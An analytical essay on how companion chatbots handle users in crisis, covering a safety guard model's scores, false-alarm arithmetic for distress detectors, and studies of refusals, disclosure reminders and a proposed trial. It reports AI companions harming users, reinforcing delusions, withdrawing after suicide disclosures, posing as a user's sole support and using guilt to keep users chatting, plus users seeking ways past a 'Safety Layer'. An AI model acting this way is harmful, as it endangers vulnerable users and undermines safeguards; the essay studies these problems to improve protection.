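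Some of the conversations labeled unsafe may also be harmless fiction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, was unsafe in 27% of conversations that tested for infidelity, one of the 13 kinds of harm. A companion who announces an affair could be cruel to a lonely user who believes in the relationship, but a user who wants a melodrama could enjoy the scene. The label would have to depend on the user, and the model has trouble telling these users apart.

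### A guard that reads the character's lines

The same project produced CompanionGuard, a separate model that could catch a character's harmful replies. It reads the conversation and the latest reply, decides whether the reply is safe, and if not, names one of the 13 harms. Liao and colleagues trained it on the failures from their test. In each failed conversation, they found the first bad reply, then labelled the conversation up to and including that reply unsafe and the conversation before it safe, so that the guard would learn where the companion's replies became harmful.

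CompanionGuard's main score is a macro-F1 of 68.31. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really were bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that the guard flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that caught two-thirds of the bad replies, and was right about two-thirds of the replies it flagged, would have an F1 of about 67. The macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 13 harms and for safe replies, so a rare harm counts as much as a common one. The best existing guard model the researchers tested, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 37.36 with the same list of harms, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.21.

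The average hides weak scores in some categories. CompanionGuard scored 76.40 on infidelity but only 24.00 on disregard for the user, probably the category closest to ignoring someone's pain. General models used as guards also had difficulty with suicide and self-harm, where Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored between 39 and 44.

F1 scores make the simpler task of telling safe replies from unsafe ones look easier than it is. CompanionGuard scored 77.46, but a guard that flagged every reply would have scored 76.2, because 528 of the 857 test examples were unsafe. Accuracy is a better guide, and CompanionGuard's was 73.5%, compared with 61.6% for flagging everything. On AICompanionBench, a set of real conversations with AI companions, CompanionGuard's macro-F1 fell to 41.52.

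CompanionGuard checks what Adrian said, so it could stop "There's room here" before the user saw it. It doesn't check whether the user is in danger, which is what a crisis panel depends on. If Adrian's reply were harmless, the guard would let it through, and nobody would ask the user anything. A companion app would need a second detector for the user's side of the conversation.

### How many alarms are real

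That second detector would run mostly on conversations without real distress, unlike a test set in which most examples are bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 100 involves real distress, and that the detector catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 that involve real distress. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (about 15%) would be real.

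The general formula, where p is the share of conversations with real distress, is

share of alarms that are real = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The share of alarms that are real depends more on how rare distress is than on how good the detector is. A detector that caught all 100 conversations but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise that share only from 15% to 17%. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

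It also matters whether the 5% applies to conversations or to messages. Suppose the detector checks every message, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently. A harmless chat with 50 user messages would then have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the mistakes would cluster in sad stories, so most users would see few false alarms, but people who role-play tragedies would be interrupted almost every time. A vendor who advertises 95% specificity should say whether the figure is per conversation or per message.

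A second check would help. In the earlier example of Adrian's question, 80% of the users in danger gave a second worrying sign, and so did 10% of the others. If Adrian asked his question whenever the detector raised an alarm, and the app stepped in only after a second sign, it would step in for 72 users in danger and about 50 others. Nearly 60% of the interventions would be justified. But the app would miss 28 of the 100 users in danger, 10 because the detector missed them and 18 because they answered as the heroine or said nothing more. Whether the second check is worth the additional misses depends on how badly a false alarm affects the person who receives it.

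### People played by models

These tests cannot measure the true value of p, because researchers decide how many of their simulated users are in danger. They usually choose most or all of them, since a test with few such users would find few failures. Only a platform's own logs could show how often users in a romance role-play are really in trouble, and someone would still have to work out which users meant what they wrote.

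Simulated users may also show clearer signs of trouble than real people do. A model told to play a suicidal person produces the signs it has learned to associate with suicide, and the chatbot it talks to has probably learned from similar text. A real user may give no sign, joke about it, or mention in passing that they have found a new home for their cat. Transluce tried to narrow this gap by using anonymised patterns from real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, but those patterns come from people talking to an assistant, who have less reason to speak as somebody else than role-play users do.

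To simulate a role-play user, a model must play a person who is playing a heroine. The difficult part is the moment when the person starts to show through the heroine, because there is no real person behind the model's words. Ghate and colleagues claim to reproduce only the outward behaviour of users, not their inner states. Their human annotators rated whether the simulated players sounded natural, not whether they were typical of any real group.

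Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by using real transcripts. In their test, DelusionEval, they take conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, cut each one off, and have a new model write the next reply. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, and longer histories led to considerably more harmful replies. This is less encouraging than Transluce's finding that the newest models reinforce delusions much less. One possible reason is that the real histories already contain many messages in which a chatbot agreed with the person, and a model tends to continue in the same way. Three weeks of Adrian's endearments could have a similar effect.

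Real transcripts also have a limit, because the person can't respond to the new reply. If a model breaks character at the crucial point, nobody can tell whether the person would have felt relieved, typed "I'm fine" or closed the app. Simulated users do respond, but their responses are a model's predictions of what a person would say, so a plain break from character that works on them may not work on real people.

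### Two weeks with real users

Deng and colleagues studied real people using a companion app they had built. It featured the 500 most popular characters they could find from Character.AI and used GPT-4.1 to generate the characters' replies. For a week, 102 adults in Australia who had used such apps before talked to the characters every day. Participants reported their mood with emojis after every five minutes of chatting, three times a day. They did not use the app during the second week. They filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, at the start and after each week.

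The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how depressed, lonely and socially anxious they were at the start. The healthy group stayed fairly stable throughout. The three vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the app, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their symptoms of depression got worse after they stopped.

Some of the relief could be a statistical effect, because people selected for high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, with or without a chatbot. That effect can't explain why anyone got worse. But all the participants used the app and then stopped, so the study doesn't show whether the chatting did harm, losing the character did, or the old problems returned. The study also excluded people who had serious mental health conditions or were in psychiatric treatment, so it may have missed the users whom a crisis detector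 most needs to find.

Even with these doubts, the results are a problem for a detector with one fixed threshold. Such a detector analyzes what users type, and the users who later got worse may have seemed to be feeling better while they were typing. When their symptoms worsened, they were sending no messages to analyze. The character can't step out of its role once the user has stopped chatting, but the company could still write to the user in its own name.

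Timing was another difficulty. The risky content that the study's app flagged in chats varied more in the vulnerable groups, both in when it appeared and in how long it lasted. An alarm set to go off after three flagged messages in one evening would catch a user who had one very bad night but miss a user who wrote one such message every few days for a month. An alarm that counted flagged messages over a month would catch the second user but might go off too late to help the first.

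The share of alarms that are real also varies between groups of users. If 1 in 20 conversations with depressed and lonely users involved real distress, about 49% of the hypothetical detector's alarms for that group would be real. If 1 in 500 conversations with everyone else did, only about 3% of the alarms for them would be real. A threshold that suits one group is therefore wrong for the other. Deng and colleagues recommend safeguards that adjust as a conversation develops, and protection based on users' vulnerability as well as their age.

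To set a lower threshold for interrupting vulnerable users, the company has to find out who they are. It could ask new users about depression and loneliness before they meet Adrian, as the researchers did, but some would lie to avoid interruptions, and the company would then hold a list of its most fragile customers. It could instead infer vulnerability from the chats, but the model would then have to distinguish the user from the heroine. Either way, Adrian or the app would interrupt the loneliest people most often.

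## What interruptions do to the people who receive them

Interrupting the loneliest users the most may protect or hurt them, depending on how people react to interruptions. A researcher could test this by having people role-play, interrupting some through the character and others from outside the story, and watching what they do next. No published experiment appears to have done this. The twelve players who rated an AI game master's responses saw only responses from inside the fiction, and the adults who preferred soft stops were predicting how teenagers would react. The most similar experiments used general assistants, so their results may not fully apply to Adrian.

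### Refusals that don't sound like refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the US, who each judged eight replies from an assistant. Each request came with an invented motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone who wanted to use them against a group of people. The assistant refused flatly, refused with a reason, refused but offered something related, complied fully, or complied partially. Partial compliance meant discussing the subject in general terms, without giving details the user could act on or mentioning a refusal.

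People liked full compliance best. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the assistant again, but by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Giving a reason helped a little, mainly because it made the reply seem more open. The user's motive had almost no effect.

An in-story redirect resembles partial compliance because both withhold something without announcing a refusal, as when Percy buttons his shirt and leaves the bedroom. The experiment therefore gives some support to having characters decline in their own voice, at least when the model only has to withhold content. But participants read only one prewritten reply, so they couldn't push back as a user might by following Percy into the corridor. Role-players may also dislike a flat refusal more than these participants did, because they lose the story as well as the answer.

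For disclosure and crisis help, the same softness is a fault, since neither works if the user doesn't notice it.

Zheng and colleagues also had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o score the replies. These often scored partial compliance lowest, and several favoured a flat refusal when the motive was malicious. A companion developer who added a fidelity score to such a reward model could therefore end up rewarding blunt refusals with one score and penalising them with the other, and neither score would teach the model to decline gracefully.

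### Leaving the story and leaving the person

Plainly breaking character pauses the story, but the model can keep talking with the user for as long as they like. A character can also abandon the user without breaking the story, for example if the user tells Adrian that they want to leave this world and he replies that he must go and see to the boats.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured something close to whether a chatbot leaves the person it is talking to. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees, 38 of whom had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year. The clinicians played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open general-purpose model. In their own words, they disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, a past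 suicide attempt or a stressful event. After each reply, they marked whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to contact someone, gave a specific resource, and invited the client to keep talking about the risk. The sessions, held in July 2025, produced 829 marked replies.

Nearly all of the model's replies expressed empathy and suggested contacting someone, but only 41% named a specific resource, and 14% invited the client to keep talking. As the disclosures added up, the replies became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite more conversation. An invitation was about a sixth as likely at the seventh disclosure as at the first. If the seventh disclosure was about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

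*An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a summary from Sentio University, where six of the study's eight authors work, describes a model that "says something kind, and then closes the door." This slightly overstates the data, since users can still write again when a reply doesn't invite them to. But the worry is reasonable. Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them. If it becomes more distant just after they admit something shameful, they may conclude that the admission was the reason and find it harder to tell the next person. Judd and colleagues base this concern on research into stigma between people. Their own study tested one model without real users, and one clinician judged each reply.

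The change would be much more abrupt with Adrian. OLMo only stopped inviting more conversation, whereas a plain break from character replaces the voice the user was confiding in, possibly just after they have said something true for the first time. The user then needs some sign that they haven't driven anyone away. The model could give it in one line, such as "I'm still here, and Adrian will be too," provided the app does keep Adrian available.

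Newer chatbots seem less likely to withdraw. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions of outside help with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history. Except for the three that recommended outside help most persistently, every chatbot offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of its replies to these refusals. The simulated user had practically asked them to, so this figure is not directly comparable with OLMo's 14%.

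All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at first. After the user declined it, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never recommended it again, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually still recommended it after the tenth refusal. Chatbots that stopped sooner tended to present themselves as the user's support more often (rank correlation −0.80). Claude Opus 5, for example, answered a refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In the same reply, it checked whether the user was safe but didn't suggest anyone else who could help.

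The same words would sound even better coming from Adrian. Staying with the person can therefore also fail, as it apparently did when Hero told Juliana Peralta that they would work through it together. Repeating the helpline number isn't obviously better. Only 0.7% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies after the change of subject included a question about the user's safety. Asking what makes it hard to call is more promising and is central to training for gatekeepers, but only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help did this. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which kind of continued conversation leads more people to seek help.

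*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, shows how repetition can feel. One participant was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Of all respondents, 16% said they simply went to sleep afterwards. The researchers consider this less desirable than a positive step, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Counting only helpline calls would make that participant's night look like a failure, although the person got through it.

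### Telling people what they already know

Supporters of repeated reminders expect that telling people a companion isn't human will make them less dependent on it. A reminder every three hours, as New York requires, might also reach a user who has half forgotten that they are talking to an AI. Some people in distress care a great deal about whether they are talking to a person. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines 1,157 crisis-counselling conversations in which clients suspected that their counsellor was an AI. One client wrote, "don't lie I don't want ai". But these clients had raised the question themselves, so their conversations are better evidence for answering it honestly than for reminding people who haven't asked.

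Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may not work and may hurt some of them. They cite several studies in which people became strongly attached to companions they knew were artificial, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't gossip about them. Confiding deepens attachment, so the reminders that lawmakers hoped would weaken these bonds could strengthen them.

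They also expect reminders to make some people sadder. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that a reminder may highlight a user's isolation when they feel safe only with the chatbot. In the worst case, a user who hears that the character can't be reached in this reality might think about dying to join it. Adrian's user wrote something very similar before receiving any reminder.

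At least some users do feel this sadness. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. But that doesn't show that a reminder would have made the sadness worse. The warning about joining a character is more speculative and draws on a final message from one young person who died. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, but don't ask lawmakers to abolish them. They suspect that reminders do more harm in conversations about loneliness than in less emotional ones.

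So they disagree with Whiteside, who wants a reminder whenever suicidal thoughts come up. One short reminder followed by a question about the person might satisfy both sides, as it might with OpenAI's objection to her advice. A message that only tells an isolated user to value human connection is a harder case.

No trial seems to have tested repeated reminders on users of companion chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the chat that read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, and every estimated effect was below 0.08 standard deviations.

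Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. These banners slightly reduced trust and the intention to come back, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained just as sure that they were in the right, were no more willing to repair the relationship, and felt just as understood and cared for. The last result matters for companions because feeling cared for is much of what draws people to Adrian.

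A label can't do much if people already know what it says. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of people who saw no label still knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of them misremembered seeing a label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which was less obvious, did make it less persuasive. By the same logic, an AI notice should matter most to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was told that Big sis Billie was real.

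These experiments weaken the case for reminding people who already know, but they don't confirm the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. Neither set of results includes loneliness or sadness, and a constant banner is easier to ignore than a message that interrupts a love scene.

It is also unclear whether breaking character to say "I'm an AI" makes users more or less likely to trust the advice that follows. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who rated simulated companion chats found chatbots less likable, and put less cognitive trust in them, when the chatbots described themselves as AI. But some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident in the information.

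### When the character seems to be taken away

Users and developers may also disagree about who is speaking during a plain break. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts from five Reddit communities about companions that had ended or changed because of deleted apps, closed platforms, new safeguards and other causes. The researchers used a language model to find relevant posts and read about 800, stopping when further posts added nothing new.

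Many posters saw the companion as separate from the platform. When a safeguard changed the replies, they believed the companion was still intact but "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and some asked for ways around the restriction. One complained that the bot kept "slipping my ai partners out of character".

These users might take a plain break to mean that the company had silenced Adrian, and try to get him back before answering the question. Supporters of the plain break assume that it makes clear who is speaking, which may not be true for these users. An outside notice fits their view of Adrian better because it comes from the company and leaves him unchanged, though they could resent it just as much. The posts can't show how common this reaction is, since they come from people who cared enough about a companion to write about losing it.

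People who had chosen the ending themselves were more likely to describe closure and move on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this is because those users knew what had changed and who had changed it, while the others didn't know whether the companion would return. People who manage to leave may also have been less dependent to begin with. Still, a chatbot that interrupts a role-play can easily avoid that uncertainty by telling the user whether the story will resume.

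The researchers propose four principles for companion apps:

- Give a relationship a clear ending, preferably one the user chooses.
- Help the user move on after a loss instead of trying endlessly to restore the companion.
- Treat role-play as practice for relationships with people.
- Direct the user towards those people.

Their mock-ups show a role-play mode with a permanent label and an always-visible exit button. A plainly artificial companion, drawn as a cloud, introduces the fictional character and returns after the scene to ask what the user learned.

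If users have already met the cloud, it could interrupt a scene to ask about suicide without leaving them to wonder who has replaced Adrian, a problem the proposal doesn't discuss. The lobby character that some of Yu and colleagues' interviewees wanted would have the same advantage. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues haven't tested any of their designs, and a user who enjoys the lighthouse role-play for its own sake may not want the cloud to teach social skills every evening.

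### Liked, used or helped

The studies record quite different things, and few of them come near the outcome that matters most in a crisis.

| Study | Whose responses | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 480 people judging single replies | Satisfaction, frustration, willingness to use the assistant again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 people after one chat | Trust, intention to return, willingness to repair a conflict |
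| *CompanionSim* | People rating simulated chats | Likability, humanlikeness, trust |
| Judd and colleagues | 43 clinicians playing clients | Whether replies followed clinical guidelines |
| Nepal and colleagues | Scripted users | Whether chatbots kept recommending outside help |
| *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* | People recalling a crisis | What they did afterwards |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | People posting on Reddit | Distress and closure, as the posts described them |

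Only the people recalling a crisis reported whether they had sought help, and nobody had randomly assigned them to different messages.

How much users like a response is a poor substitute for that outcome. Zheng and colleagues' participants reacted best to full compliance even when they were playing someone malicious. Continued use can also mislead. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when a user said goodbye, and these tactics increased engagement. A company that used the usual engagement test to choose among redirects, plain breaks and panels could pick whichever one best kept a person in danger chatting. But a message isn't safe just because people dislike it, as the frustrated user who never called the helpline shows.

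### A trial of the three forms

A better test would randomly assign users of companion chatbots to an in-story redirect, a plain break or an outside notice, and count how many then sought help. Participants would be adults who already use a companion and have agreed in advance that the app may interrupt them in different ways. The same detector would monitor every conversation. The software would assign each user a form of interruption when the detector first flagged one of their conversations, and use that form for them from then on.

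Each form would include the same question and the same offer of help, and would remain available for the same length of time, so the main difference would be who was speaking. Users who openly said that they intended to die would leave the experiment at once and talk to a trained person. An independent board would watch the results and stop the trial if one form was clearly doing harm.

The main outcome would be whether the user contacted a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust within a week. The researchers would need to ask by phone or text, because people who quit the app after a plain break in character would otherwise be missing from the results. They could also count taps on the helpline link, but that would miss users who phoned a relative instead. They should measure distress the next day and a week later, and ask users who they thought had been speaking. They should also check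 whether users still mentioned dark thoughts afterwards, because a message that taught people to hide such thoughts would lead to fewer alarms and could look like a success.

The researchers would have to analyse everyone who set off an alarm, so the trial would have to be large. If they analysed only the users who confirmed that they were in danger, the groups might not be comparable, because people may be more willing to admit danger to Adrian than to a panel, or the other way round.

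Suppose that 15% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a distress detector, and that 10% of the users in danger seek help after a redirect and 20% do after a plain break, while nobody else needs to. Among all users who trigger an alarm, 1.5% would then seek help after a redirect and 3% after a plain break. A trial would need about 2,040 users in each of three groups, or 6,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference after allowing for the comparisons among the groups. If the plain break were only one percentage point better for users in danger, the trial would need more than 430,000 users in total, and only a large platform could run it.

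Research on companion chatbots has used random assignment before, on a much smaller scale. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on their social health.

A cheaper experiment could come first. A few hundred adults who are not in crisis could play a scene with Adrian, receive one of the three interruptions, and then say who they thought was asking and whether they had answered as themselves or as the heroine. This would test the assumption behind the plain break, that people mistake a character's sincere question for part of the story, though it wouldn't measure whether people seek help.
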